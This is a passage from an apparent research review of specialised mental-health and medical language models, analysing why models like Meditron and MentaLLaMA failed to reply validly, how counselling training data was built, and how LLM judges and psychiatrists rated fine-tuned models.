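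Li and colleagues also ran this judge at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word, so at 0.7 the judge may give different verdicts on a borderline answer between runs. In their main comparison of judges, they used a temperature of 0 for most models, which makes verdicts more repeatable. The randomness hardly matters for Meditron, but it is another reason not to rank the two MentaLLaMA models.

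A more serious gap is that no general-purpose model went through the same check, so a normal score is unknown. It might be 100, but GPT-4 declined in many of its answers and referred the person to a professional, and a judge with no definition of "valid" could reject those answers. If GPT-4 had scored 85, MentaLLaMA's result would look ordinary. Li and colleagues could have run this comparison, since they already had 400 answers to the same 100 questions from three general-purpose models and the therapists of CounselChat.

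The most informative control for MentaLLaMA-chat-13B would be Llama-2-13B-chat, the general-purpose model its developers started from, because comparing the two would separate the effect of the extra training from the weaknesses of an old model. Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *PsychEthicsBench* on a different task, multiple-choice questions about Australian professional ethics. Llama-2-13B-chat chose exactly the right answers to 49.0% of the questions, and MentaLLaMA-13B to 21.4%. The extra training evidently lowered the model's score, but the score could have fallen because the model lost knowledge or because it no longer answered in the required form. Only the second explanation bears directly on whether it would reply to a person in distress.

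The way the questions were presented may matter as much as the choice of models. Li and colleagues describe a standard instruction for every model in the main study, with no example answers, but they don't say whether the pilot used each specialised model's own chat template. A wrong template could have caused some of the non-replies. A model without instruction tuning also often needs a few sample exchanges in the prompt before it answers. Li and colleagues tried sample answers on the nine general-purpose models, mostly with little benefit, though GPT-3.5 Turbo's apathy rate fell from 0.85 to 0.42. They report no such trial for Meditron. Its 19 valid answers come from one set-up, so they could underestimate what it can do with a suitable prompt.

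### Newer specialised models

Meditron-70B and both MentaLLaMA models date from 2023, and developers have since built specialised models from much stronger base models. Several studies from 2026 test these newer models, but they measure quality, safety or knowledge and don't repeat the yes-or-no validity check.

*Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparable study. It fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four different sets of synthetic counselling dialogue and gave the models the 100 CounselChat questions and the 120 adversarial ones. On the 20 adversarial questions for each fault, GPT-4o judged between 0 and 20% of the answers judgmental and between 0 and 10% apathetic. Those rates are far below MentaLLaMA's, but a different model judged MentaLLaMA's answers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. With only 20 questions per fault, one answer also changes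 a rate by five points.

On the ordinary questions, the four models averaged between 3.91 and 4.30 out of 5 for specificity. These averages are reassuring, since an irrelevant answer should get a 1, but they don't show how many answers were valid. The best model could have given 17 irrelevant answers out of 100 and still averaged 4.3 if the other 83 had all received full marks. The true number is probably much smaller, because judges rarely give full marks to everything. Counting the 1s would give a better estimate of the number of irrelevant answers than the average does.

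In a broader test, *TrustMH-Bench*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six specialised models, including MentaLLaMA and Meditron's successors Meditron3-8B and Meditron3-70B, with six general-purpose ones. They again used GPT-4.1 as the judge, but set the temperature to 0 for all models. The specialised models did fairly well in conversation but badly on tasks that required knowledge or the recognition of risk. MentaLLaMA answered 24.7% of the questions on mental-health knowledge correctly. The finding about conversation would be surprising if most of the specialised models' outputs had been non-replies, but the group includes models built for dialogue, such as SoulChat2. Here too, a non-reply could get good marks on some of the criteria for emotional support, which were fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness.

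*CARE-MH* reran the main part of *CounselBench* with newer judges, and most results came within 0.05 of the originals. This is good evidence that the benchmark's scores are stable, but it covers only answers from general-purpose models and therapists. *CARE-MH* could not fully reproduce MentalChat16K, because companies had withdrawn the commercial models used as judges and newer judges gave identical answers lower scores. Anyone can still download the specialised models used in our pilot, but repeating it with a different judge might also change the counts, even if the answers were identical.

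One recent comparison, *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, does include a control, although it counts unanswered questions rather than invalid answers. ChatGPT and OpenEvidence answered all 50 questions, while MIND answered 38. The Wilson interval for MIND's share is 63–86%, which overlaps with the intervals for both MentaLLaMA models. But a person who got no answer from MIND would at least know to look elsewhere.

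## How the training text shapes the answer

In the pilot, Meditron gave no reply far more often than the two MentaLLaMA models did. Much of this difference probably comes from their training text. Meditron was trained mostly on research papers and had no training in answering requests. The MentaLLaMA models started from models that could already hold a conversation and were then trained to label posts. All three models are now obsolete as products, but developers still train new models with the same two loss functions.

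### What each loss rewards

One formula covers both continued pretraining and instruction tuning:

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Here $m_i$ is 1, except that instruction tuning masks the request by setting it to 0 there. At each position the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, which it converts into a probability. Training moves the scores against the gradient,

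$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = m_i\,\bigl(p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = x_i]\bigr),$$

where the last term is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. The real token therefore becomes more likely and the rest less likely. Where $m_i$ is 0, the prediction has no effect on training. If a 100-token reply follows a 300-token post, three quarters of the terms in the full sum concern how people write posts. With the request masked out, every term concerns the reply.

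Neither version rewards helpfulness. The average loss equals the unpredictability of the text plus a penalty for any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, so it is lowest when the two agree. A perfectly trained model would therefore answer a personal question with whatever usually follows such a question in its training text. It will learn to reply even without the mask if counsellors' replies usually follow. But if the "requests" are titles and the "replies" are abstracts, the mask will only make it better at writing abstracts.

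Often a message $x$ could belong to several kinds of document, and the continuation $y$ then depends on which kind the model infers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, k), \qquad p(k \mid x) \propto p(k)\,p(x \mid k).$$

Here $k$ is the kind of document, $p(k)$ is how common that kind is, and $p(x \mid k)$ is how likely a document of that kind is to contain the message $x$. A language model doesn't calculate this explicitly, but the formula describes how it must behave to achieve low loss. We can also use the formula to check the obvious explanation for Meditron's abstracts.

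### Meditron and the next document

Hernández Cano and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2, not from the chat version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Besides medical text, their training mixture, GAP-Replay, contains a little general text. This is the "replay", which is there to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns from new material. The published counts for the training set give the following shares and average lengths:

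| Text | Documents | Share of documents | Share of tokens | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 15.7 million | 74% | 12% | 350 |
| Full papers | 4.9 million | 23% | 87% | 8,300 |
| General text | 494,000 | 2% | 0.9% | 850 |
| Clinical guidelines | 41,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2,600 |

Most of Meditron's training text came from full papers, but three in four documents were abstracts. The developers placed each title directly before its text, so the training data contained millions of short titles followed by abstracts. The closest thing to a conversation was probably in the guidelines, some of which address patients, or in the general text, which included the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The guidelines and general text together supplied about 1% of the tokens.

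The number of abstracts in Meditron's training text probably isn't enough to explain why it writes them. Abstracts outnumber general documents by 32 to 1, but under the formula, a document is still more likely to be general text if its opening message is more than 32 times as likely to appear in general text as in an abstract. A first-person account of never being good enough surely meets that condition. Llama 2 had also been trained on a great deal of ordinary web text before Meditron's training began, which should have made the account even easier to recognise as general text.

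The answer about parathyroid surgery points to a different explanation. If Meditron had treated the post as a title, we would expect an abstract about self-esteem, but its answer had almost nothing to do with the post. Developers commonly pack unrelated documents into one long training sequence. If Meditron's developers did this too, the model learned that the end of one text is a poor guide to the subject of the next, which is usually an abstract. Since the post had no cue that a reply should follow, the model may have treated it as a finished document and started a new one. This is a guess based on one printed example, but it explains the odd choice of subject, which the number of abstracts alone does not.

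The developers' trials with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model also suggest that its gains depended closely on the training text. They trained one version on papers and general text and another on the same mixture plus abstracts and guidelines, then fine-tuned both on each exam. The added text raised accuracy from 63.2% to 74.4% on PubMedQA, where the model reads an abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. Accuracy rose by only about one point on two sets of medical exam questions and fell by two points on a broader medical test.

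Li and colleagues call the model they tested Meditron-70B. EPFL's *Model Card for Meditron-70B-v1.0* describes the release of that name as a foundation model "without finetuning or instruction-tuning", which makes it a base model. The sample command on its download page gives it the words "Once upon a time," to continue. EPFL says its own team got answers from the model either by putting three or five worked examples before the question or by fine-tuning the model on the task.

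EPFL also used special markers labelled "system", "question" and "answer", but requires that format only for its fine-tuned versions. Those versions would be a poor choice for counselling because they learned to answer exam questions. Hernández Cano and colleagues print a sample in which the correct output is the letter and text of one option in a question about ultrasound.

Worked examples in the prompt can achieve much of what fine-tuning does. With five examples, the raw 70B model scored 79.8% on PubMedQA, compared with 80.0% for the version fine-tuned for that test. The examples establish what kind of document the model should continue. One of the developers' chat templates uses the same method, inserting a question about untreated listeria and a long, complete answer before the user's question. Li and colleagues could have inserted CounselChat exchanges in the same way. Three exchanges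 at the study's maximum lengths (500 words for a post and 250 for an answer) would take up roughly 3,000 of the 4,096 tokens that Meditron can process at once, leaving just enough room for a new post and its answer.

Later Meditron models differ in their starting points. OpenMeditron, the initiative behind Meditron-3, built its 70B version on Llama 3.1 and still describes the series as foundation models, so it would not be surprising if one of them failed to reply. A newer release, *Apertus 70B MeditronFO*, starts from a model that already follows instructions. Its developers trained it on 601,000 examples, including medical questions with answers. The examples total about 150 million tokens, one three-hundredth of the size of GAP-Replay. In the documentation's example, which uses the proper chat template, the user asks for a differential diagnosis for a 62-year-old woman with breathlessness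 and a cough. A model with this training very probably replies to personal questions too, although it may reply as if to a fellow clinician.

### MentaLLaMA and the third person

Yang and colleagues computed the loss only on response tokens, so the choice of loss does not explain MentaLLaMA's non-replies. The content of the training responses is a more likely cause. The training data, IMHI, combines ten existing datasets that cover eight tasks: detecting depression, stress, loneliness, various mental disorders, the causes of stress, the causes of depression or suicidal thoughts, dimensions of wellness, and interpersonal risk factors. Nearly half of the training examples (34,822 of 72,095) come from a single dataset and contain the question "What mental disorder symptoms does this post show?"

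The original datasets had labels but no detailed explanations, so Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write the explanations. Experts wrote 35 sample explanations for each dataset. ChatGPT received the correct label, along with two of these samples for each possible label.

One of the posts reads like a plea for help. The writer met a smiling cashier, "felt all warm inside", and is now home alone and wishing for a girlfriend. The task is to decide whether the post shows the spiritual dimension of wellness. ChatGPT explained that it does not, because "the individual expresses a desire for companionship and a girlfriend" but doesn't mention a search for meaning. The style is impersonal because the task calls for it. Yang and colleagues print this as a case where ChatGPT disagreed with the dataset's label, so an expert had to check it.

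All ten question templates refer to "the poster" or "the post". Someone who asks whether the poster suffers from depression is presumably not the poster, so "you seem very low" would be a strange answer. The third person is correct throughout the training data and is wrong only when the poster is also the one asking, but IMHI has no examples of this.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the skill transfers to new tasks by removing four of the datasets, retraining the models and testing them on the tasks left out. On identifying disorders from tweets, the 13B model scored 70.7 on a 100-point measure of accuracy (weighted F1), while Llama 2 without this training scored 25.3. On interpersonal risk factors, the scores were 65.5 and 38.9. This ability to transfer is a strength in a screening tool. But if the model analyses posts when asked new questions about them, it may also analyse posts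 that come with no such question.

The 13B model's printed non-reply only partly fits this account. It has the detached, judging tone of IMHI, but it has no label, and it criticises a "response", while IMHI's questions are about posts. The wording of the prompt may have contributed. In the main study, Li and colleagues told each model to read "the post" and provide a "response", and every IMHI request begins with the word "Post". If they used the same instruction in the pilot, MentaLLaMA could have treated the whole input as another item to assess. Replacing "post" with "message" in the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

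The larger MentaLLaMA model has a different base. According to the MentaLLaMA project's *MentaLLaMA 33B lora*, its developers fine-tuned Vicuna-33B and used LoRA because they had limited computing power. Vicuna is a chat model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The 33B version was built on the first generation of Llama, since Meta never released a 33B version of Llama 2. Li and colleagues' explanation that the MentaLLaMA models suffer from an older Llama 2 base is therefore correct only for the 13B model, because the 33B model's base is even older. The Chinese answer probably owes more to Vicuna than to IMHI, because IMHI's posts are in English and the shared conversations were in several languages.

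### Training on replies from Reddit

In *From Reddit to Generative AI*, Kursuncu, Padhi and colleagues (2025) trained models on replies to people in distress. They fine-tuned two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7B version of Llama 2, on posts from the Reddit forum r/Anxiety and the comments beneath them, calculating the loss only on the comments. To select better material, they kept only posts with at least one comment whose upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than four. This left 26,450 of 544,377 posts, and they used 21,000 of them for training.

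Evaluators with clinical experience then read 1,400 answers, 350 from each model before and after fine-tuning. Two people judged every answer, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the share of answers that met each criterion.

| Criterion | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | Llama 2 | Llama 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 96.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Practical and relevant | 85.7% | 52.2% | 92.3% | 68.6% |
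| Empathetic | 94.1% | 70.4% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Sympathetic | 42.7% | 10.1% | 25.6% | 11.4% |
| Free of toxic language | 100% | 95.9% | 100% | 98.1% |

The fine-tuned models still sounded like people, but they became less useful and less warm, and they took on some of the forum's style. The reading level of GPT-3.5's answers fell from about US ninth grade to sixth grade, which might help an anxious reader. Its computer-calculated score for reflecting the person's concern back to them fell from 0.24 to 0.07. A popular comment on Reddit may be funny, or may just report that the same thing happened to the commenter. Hearing that from a fellow sufferer can be comforting, but a language model has no such experience to share.

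The fall in practical and relevant answers is the most striking result but the least secure. The first two evaluators agreed on only 49.7% of answers for this criterion, about what random guessing would produce. They may have read the criterion differently because it combines two qualities. For example, "I get this every night too" is relevant but hardly practical. I would not dismiss the result, because random mistakes would normally shrink a gap between models rather than create one of 24 or 34 points. But it may mostly reflect a loss of practical advice, with little change in relevance. The falls in empathy and sympathy are better supported, with agreement of about 70% on each.

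Kursuncu and colleagues published in 2025, but both of their models date from 2023, and newer models may respond differently to the same training. Their study still helps interpret MentaLLaMA because they fine-tuned models from the same period on a different kind of response. Training on real replies seems to keep a model's answers in the form of a reply, but their quality depends on who wrote the training replies.

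### Four possible causes

The best explanation for Meditron's output is that its training text lacked suitable replies. Its developers confirm that the released model had no instruction tuning, and the output is the kind of text it was trained on. For MentaLLaMA, the labelling task is a plausible cause of the impersonal answers, but most of its answers to CounselChat posts were valid, so the model had largely kept its earlier conversational behaviour.

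A missing or unsuitable chat template could explain some of MentaLLaMA's failures. Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that wording matters. They trained the same 7B base model on the same posts and labels in two formats, questions and sentences to complete. The question format did better on eight of the ten test sets. It scored 71.7 against 61.6 on stress detection, but nearly nine points lower than the other format on one depression dataset. The Meditron base model never had a chat template, but its prompt did not make clear that an answer should come next.

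Meditron and MentaLLaMA differed in what they could forget during further training. Meditron could not have forgotten instruction tuning, because it started from Llama 2's base model, which had none. It may have lost some of its general ability to continue a forum page with an answer. In the developers' small-scale trials, mixing general text with the papers raised average exam accuracy from 54.6% to 56.2%, but exam scores are a poor measure of that ability. The smaller MentaLLaMA model could have forgotten much more. It started from a model that Meta had already tuned with instructions and human feedback, and Yang and colleagues then trained it for up to ten passes on IMHI, with no ordinary conversation mixed in.

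The age of the base model is the weakest of the four explanations for non-replies. Before Kursuncu and colleagues fine-tuned it, a 7B Llama 2 (presumably the chat version) gave human-like answers to anxious people 99.4% of the time, and evaluators called 92.3% of its answers practical and relevant. So a model of the same generation, about half the size of the smaller MentaLLaMA, could evidently reply.

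Researchers could separate these causes with experiments like the following:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of response in training | Train one chat model on IMHI's posts with labels, and a copy on the same posts with supportive replies | Only the copy with labels produces commentaries |
| Unsuitable prompt or template | Give the released models the same posts as plain text, in the correct template, and after three worked examples | Non-replies disappear without further training |
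| Forgetting | Repeat MentaLLaMA's training with general conversations mixed in | The model replies to people again and still labels posts correctly |
| Old base model | Test Llama-2-13B-chat and Vicuna-33B without the extra training | They fail to reply about as often as MentaLLaMA |

The prompt and base-model experiments need no training, and 100 posts would be enough to detect quite a small improvement. Suppose the correct template turns some non-replies into replies and no replies into non-replies. If the template made no difference, changes would be equally likely in either direction, and the chance that all $n$ changes went the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^n$. Six changes in the same direction would therefore be reasonably convincing ($p = 0.03$). MentaLLaMA-chat-13B had 19 answers to fix, so even fixing some of them should produce a detectable improvement. However, each setting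 needs several answers per post, because a model that samples its words at random can give a valid reply on one run and an abstract on the next.

LoRA makes an even more direct test possible for the 33B model, because a researcher can add the trained correction to Vicuna's weights in any strength:

$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha BA, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The model is plain Vicuna at $\alpha = 0$ and MentaLLaMA at $\alpha = 1$. If non-replies become steadily more common as $\alpha$ rises, the mental-health training caused them. That training did not cause the Chinese replies to English posts if Vicuna gives just as many of them.

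For Meditron, researchers could also compare probabilities directly without waiting for the model to write anything. They would take a post $x$, a therapist's reply $r$ and an unrelated abstract $a$, and calculate

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{Meditron}}(r \mid x)}{p_{\text{Llama 2}}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{Meditron}}(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{Llama 2}}(a \mid x)}.$$

A negative value means that the medical training favoured the abstract over the reply. Dividing by Llama 2's probabilities corrects for differences in how long the texts are and how easy they are to predict. Meditron's training probably makes abstracts more likely after any text, so the researchers should repeat the calculation with three example exchanges placed before the post. If the abstract then loses its advantage, a developer could fix much of the problem with a better prompt; otherwise, the model needs training on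 replies.

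## Models fine-tuned on counselling dialogue

Counselling dialogue contains thousands of replies to people in difficulty, which Meditron's training text lacked. But recorded sessions are scarce and confidential, and transcribed speech makes poor training material. Many developers therefore have a language model rewrite real sessions or invent new ones, so the "counselling" data used to train a model may not include any sentence that a counsellor actually said.

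### From a session to a training pair

Psych8k, the training set for ChatCounselor, was made from recordings of accredited and experienced counsellors. Many turns in the transcripts, some little more than a murmur, held too little information for a model to learn from. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 cut the transcripts into sections of ten rounds and condense each section into one client message and one counsellor reply, each longer than 50 words. This produced 8,187 pairs, about 31 per client.

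The paper prints one example before and after this processing, in which a client called Sara has lost a baby. In the transcript, the therapist asks about her husband, her family, and any earlier depression or treatment, then suggests interpersonal psychotherapy, a short treatment focused on relationships. The therapist also asks whether she would consider CBT or medication. Sara says only then that she doesn't want medication, because she hopes to conceive again, and that she doesn't want written homework either.

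In GPT-4's version, Sara says nearly all of this in her first message, including that she refuses medication. The counsellor then asks whether she is open to "a combination of psychotherapy and medication". That question was reasonable in the session, but here it ignores what she has just said. GPT-4 also left out her objection to homework, although the reply still suggests CBT, which usually involves homework.

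A model trained on such pairs learns to treat one message as a person's whole history and to recommend a treatment straight away. Liu and colleagues wanted a model that did nearly the opposite, but their prompt allowed the counsellor only one question, and none if the client reported feeling better. They also told GPT-4 to leave out any words that would trigger OpenAI's content policy, which may have removed talk of suicide or abuse, where a counselling model most needs good examples.

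Even so, ChatCounselor seems to have learned some counselling habits from its training. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 229 questions, judging them on seven counselling strategies. ChatCounselor beat four open models of similar size. Vicuna, the model it was fine-tuned from, came close on direct advice but did worse at reflecting what the client had said and asking for more information. GPT-4 had also written the training replies, so a shared style may explain part of ChatCounselor's advantage. ChatCounselor still lost to ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's tendency to favour long answers and lists of suggestions.

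For the interview half of MentalChat16K, Xu and colleagues could not send transcripts to a commercial service, because they came from an ongoing clinical trial. They ran Mistral-7B-Instruct on their own machines and had it summarise each page of 378 transcripts as a single exchange. A page can end in the middle of a subject, so some exchanges probably lack the remark that would make sense of them. After removing very short ones, they had 6,338 pairs. (Their summary table gives this figure for the synthetic half, but it also reports 16.8 pairs per session, and 378 sessions at that rate make about 6,350.)

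The sessions also involved an unusual group, caregivers of people in hospice or palliative care, who received problem-solving therapy from coaches. Of the 421 caregivers who gave their details, 415 were women, most of them white. A model could learn a good deal from these sessions about exhaustion and grief, but much less about problems such as a teenager's first panic attack.

### Conversations that never took place

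Synthetic dialogue avoids the privacy problem and can cover any topic. For the other half of MentalChat16K, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 9,775 messages from imaginary clients and then answered them. Xu and colleagues specified 33 topics, in the proportions found on CounselChat, and reviewed a random 100 pairs, about 1%. GPT-3.5's style shapes both the clients' problems and the replies. An imaginary client is likely to describe one difficulty clearly and ask for the kind of help GPT-3.5 is good at giving.

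Newer methods generate whole sessions. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) divides the counsellor's work among several language-model agents, most of them running on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One agent reads the client's intake form and first remark and writes a CBT plan. At each turn, five others each draft a reply using a different technique: reflecting the client's words, asking a question, suggesting a solution, reassuring the client that their reaction is normal, or explaining some psychology. Another agent chooses the techniques that suit that turn, and a final one merges the drafts. A language model also plays the client, with a positive, neutral or negative attitude. This method produced 442 usable sessions of 40 turns.

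Seven licensed clinical psychologists compared 50 MAGneT sessions with 50 from a simpler method and preferred MAGneT's in 77.2% of cases, averaged over nine aspects of counselling. Mandal and colleagues made the simpler method's sessions by giving a single model an adapted version of the Psych8k prompt. The method is also called Psych8k, but its sessions don't come from Liu and colleagues' recordings. The result therefore doesn't show that invented sessions are better than real ones. It is good evidence for dividing the work among several agents when the model is small, but a single Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters did better than the team of small agents.

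They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set of sessions and had GPT-4o score the results on six skills from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 6. The model trained on MAGneT's sessions averaged 3.70, and the one trained on the simpler sessions averaged 3.28. The paper reports this as a 6.9% improvement, meaning 6.9% of the scale's length. MAGneT's own sessions had averaged 3.75, so one small model nearly matched the team that generated them on this scale. The simpler sessions, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written itself, had averaged 3.48, so training on them brought no improvement.

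GPT-4o estimated that clients with a negative attitude lost 0.15 points of positive emotion on a five-point scale in MAGneT's sessions, against 0.01 in the comparison sessions. The psychologists, however, preferred MAGneT's sessions with such clients on all nine aspects. Mandal and colleagues conclude from this apparent disagreement that GPT-4o was a biased judge. But both results may be right, because GPT-4o scored the client's mood while the psychologists compared the counselling, and a good session can leave someone feeling worse for a while.

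### Interviews against synthetic text

Xu and colleagues tested directly which kind of text makes a better counselling model. They fine-tuned seven open models with QLoRA on the interviews, on the synthetic pairs and on both, making 21 tuned models. Five had about 7 billion parameters, and the other two were versions of the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Training took five passes over the data on a single data-centre processor and adjusted about 2% of each model's parameters.

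GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 scored every model's answers to the 200 test questions on the seven metrics described earlier. For 50 of the questions, the four human raters ranked seven answers, which came from the untuned model, its three tuned versions, ChatCounselor and two companion chatbots called Samantha. Each cell below gives the two judges' average score out of 10, then the average human rank, where 1 is best.

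| Starting model | Untuned | Interviews | Synthetic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.02 (4.45) | 7.66 (3.79) | 7.87 (3.65) | 7.83 (3.55) |
| Mistral | 6.32 (5.15) | 7.78 (3.30) | 7.92 (1.90) | 7.87 (2.60) |
| Mixtral | 6.74 (5.60) | 7.77 (2.55) | 8.03 (1.90) | 7.83 (3.05) |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 5.55 (6.25) | 7.79 (3.10) | 8.04 (1.55) | 7.88 (2.70) |
| Vicuna | 7.20 (3.75) | 7.80 (3.85) | 7.85 (4.00) | 7.78 (3.37) |
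| Zephyr | 7.63 (4.20) | 7.80 (2.90) | 7.89 (2.05) | 7.90 (2.85) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7.99 (3.20) | 7.76 (2.55) | 8.04 (2.35) | 7.89 (3.10) |

The judges scored 19 of the 21 tuned models higher than their starting models, all except two versions of Mistral-Instruct. People also ranked 19 of the tuned models higher, but their exceptions were two versions of Vicuna.

The untuned models scored between 4.02 and 7.99, and the tuned ones between 7.66 and 8.04, so a model's gain depended mostly on how low its score was before tuning. Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral are base models, so some of their gain must come from learning to reply at all. The judges scored Mistral-Instruct above 18 of the 21 tuned models, although Xu and colleagues had given it no counselling data.

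Mixtral-Instruct scored lower than the base version of Mixtral in the first experiment, despite its instruction tuning. When *CARE-MH* had both models answer the questions again, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Mixtral-Instruct 4.93 for overall quality and the base version 3.00. An unsuitable prompt or chat template in the first experiment could explain the reversal. If so, part of Mixtral-Instruct's apparent 2.5-point gain from fine-tuning came from correcting the faulty set-up.

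Which training text scored better depended on the judge. Comparing the four versions of each starting model on each metric gives 49 rankings. GPT-4 Turbo ranked the version trained on synthetic text first in 48 of them, while Gemini Pro ranked the version trained on interviews first, or tied for first, in 42. Averaged over all models and metrics, GPT-4 Turbo scored the synthetic versions 0.48 points higher than the interview versions, and Gemini Pro scored them 0.11 points lower.

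If $q$ is the true advantage of the synthetic versions and $b$ is each judge's bias towards them, then

$$q + b_{\text{GPT}} = 0.48, \qquad q + b_{\text{Gemini}} = -0.11.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the biases differ by 0.59 points, but $q$ can't be calculated from the scores alone. Synthetic text is better by half a point if GPT-4 Turbo is unbiased, while the interviews are slightly better if Gemini Pro is. Xu and colleagues also average the two judges' scores and conclude that synthetic text is better, which holds only if the biases roughly cancel out. Synthetic text has the higher average mainly because GPT-4 Turbo's preference for it is four times as large as Gemini Pro's preference for the interviews.

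### What it means that GPT-3.5 wrote the answers

Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 Turbo favours text resembling that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. This is plausible but probably not the whole explanation, because the human raters also ranked the synthetic version first for five of the seven starting models. However, none of the raters was a clinician, and they could have preferred those answers for their fluency.

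GPT-4 Turbo's preference was strongest on boundaries (0.64 points) and safety (0.59). The boundaries metric rewards an answer for making its limits clear and directing people to professional help. GPT-3.5 usually does this, but a coach has little reason to, since the client is already talking to a professional. GPT-4 Turbo's preference may therefore reflect a real difference in content, which arises because one side of a therapy session is being used as a standalone answer to a stranger.

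Whichever explanation is right, a model trained on these pairs learns to imitate a general-purpose chatbot. Xu and colleagues didn't include GPT-3.5 in the comparison. If it had answered the 200 questions and scored about 8, the experiment would show that a small model can copy a bigger one, which is useful for privacy and cost, but not that specialised training produces a better counsellor than general training.

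The interviews have a similar flaw, because Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the final wording of those pairs and was also one of the seven models tuned. Its score fell from 7.99 to 7.76 after it was trained on its own paraphrases. The human raters preferred the tuned version, so it may have learned something from the sessions that the judges missed. To better test what real sessions contribute, researchers could have counsellors write the replies, then train one model on the counsellors' words and another on a language model's paraphrase of them.

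### How much general instruction tuning already supplies

*CARE-MH* includes several relatives of Mistral that differ in their further training. Here are their scores for overall quality, out of 10, from two judges:

| Model | Further training | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.1 | None | 2.81 | 6.97 |
| Samantha 1.2 | Companionship | 3.88 | 7.91 |
| Zephyr | General assistance | 3.92 | 7.86 |
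| Mistral-Instruct 0.2 | General instructions | 6.30 | 8.19 |

In Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings, Samantha, which was trained as a companion, scored about one point higher than the base model, while Mistral AI's general instruction tuning raised the score by three and a half points. This suggests that developers who want good counselling answers should start from a well-tuned general model and test whether counselling data improves it further, since almost any dialogue data looks effective when training starts from the base model.

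This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of training data. Zephyr also had general training, and it scored no better than Samantha, so general training isn't enough by itself. Mistral-Instruct is version 0.2, while the base model and the model Zephyr was built from are version 0.1, and Mistral AI may have changed more than the instruction data between versions. Samantha's developers trained it on philosophy, psychology and personal relationships to act as a sentient companion, not a counsellor. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, Mistral-Instruct still ranks first, but its lead over Samantha shrinks from 2.42 points to 0.28. To separate these influences, researchers could train one copy of the same Mistral version on general instructions and another on an equal amount of counselling dialogue.

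Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ChatCounselor, the only model in this group trained on counselling sessions, a score of 3.09, and gave Vicuna 1.5, a general chat model, 3.94. ChatCounselor was fine-tuned from an older Vicuna, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the counselling data either. The two models scored almost the same on relevance, at 7.80 and 7.91, so both usually addressed the question. The Llama 2 base model scored 2.79 on relevance, which suggests many non-replies. But Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged unlicensed medical or therapeutic advice in 20% of ChatCounselor's answers and 6% of Vicuna's. This is consistent with the training pair in which Sara's counsellor proposes three treatments in one reply. Llama 3.3 flagged almost none of either model's answers, so clinicians need to check the difference.

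*CARE-MH* didn't rerun any of the 21 models that Xu and colleagues tuned, so the main finding of Xu and colleagues, that this training improves a model, still depends on two outdated judges and four people without clinical training.

### Ten psychiatrists and a blind comparison

A Korean study provides much better human evidence. *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling* (Han, So and colleagues, 2026) used 1,558 diary entries from 380 users of a mental-health app. An AI system had drafted a reply to each entry, and psychiatrists and clinical psychologists had revised it. Unlike Psych8k, this dataset keeps the users' own words.

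Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: SK Telecom's Korean-optimised A.X 4.0 Light, LG's bilingual EXAONE 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They trained the models more heavily than usual, with 20 passes over the data and LoRA adapters of rank 256, because lighter training had led to drifting and invented content. Ten psychiatrists with about ten years' experience then rated replies to 50 later diary entries, without knowing whether each reply came from a fine-tuned model or GPT-4o. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

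| Dimension | GPT-4o | A.X 4.0 Light | EXAONE 3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualisation | 3.44 | 3.31 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Supportiveness | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.05 | 3.08 |
| Safety | 3.33 | 3.11 | 3.09 | 3.08 |

A.X, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, did not differ significantly from GPT-4o in supportiveness ($p = 0.26$) or cultural appropriateness ($p = 0.58$). Han and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the two are equal, but A.X evidently came close. GPT-4o was significantly better in individualisation ($p = 0.03$) and safety ($p < 0.001$), and it beat the other two models on every measure. The psychiatrists did not rate any of the four models highly, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

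Han and colleagues didn't test the models before fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much of A.X's performance came from it. All three models were fine-tuned on the same data, but A.X scored 0.22 to 0.25 points higher than the others in cultural appropriateness. Its earlier training in Korean is a likely reason. The researchers also used GPT-5 as a judge to choose sampling settings for the small models but ran GPT-4o on its defaults, which may have helped the small models slightly.

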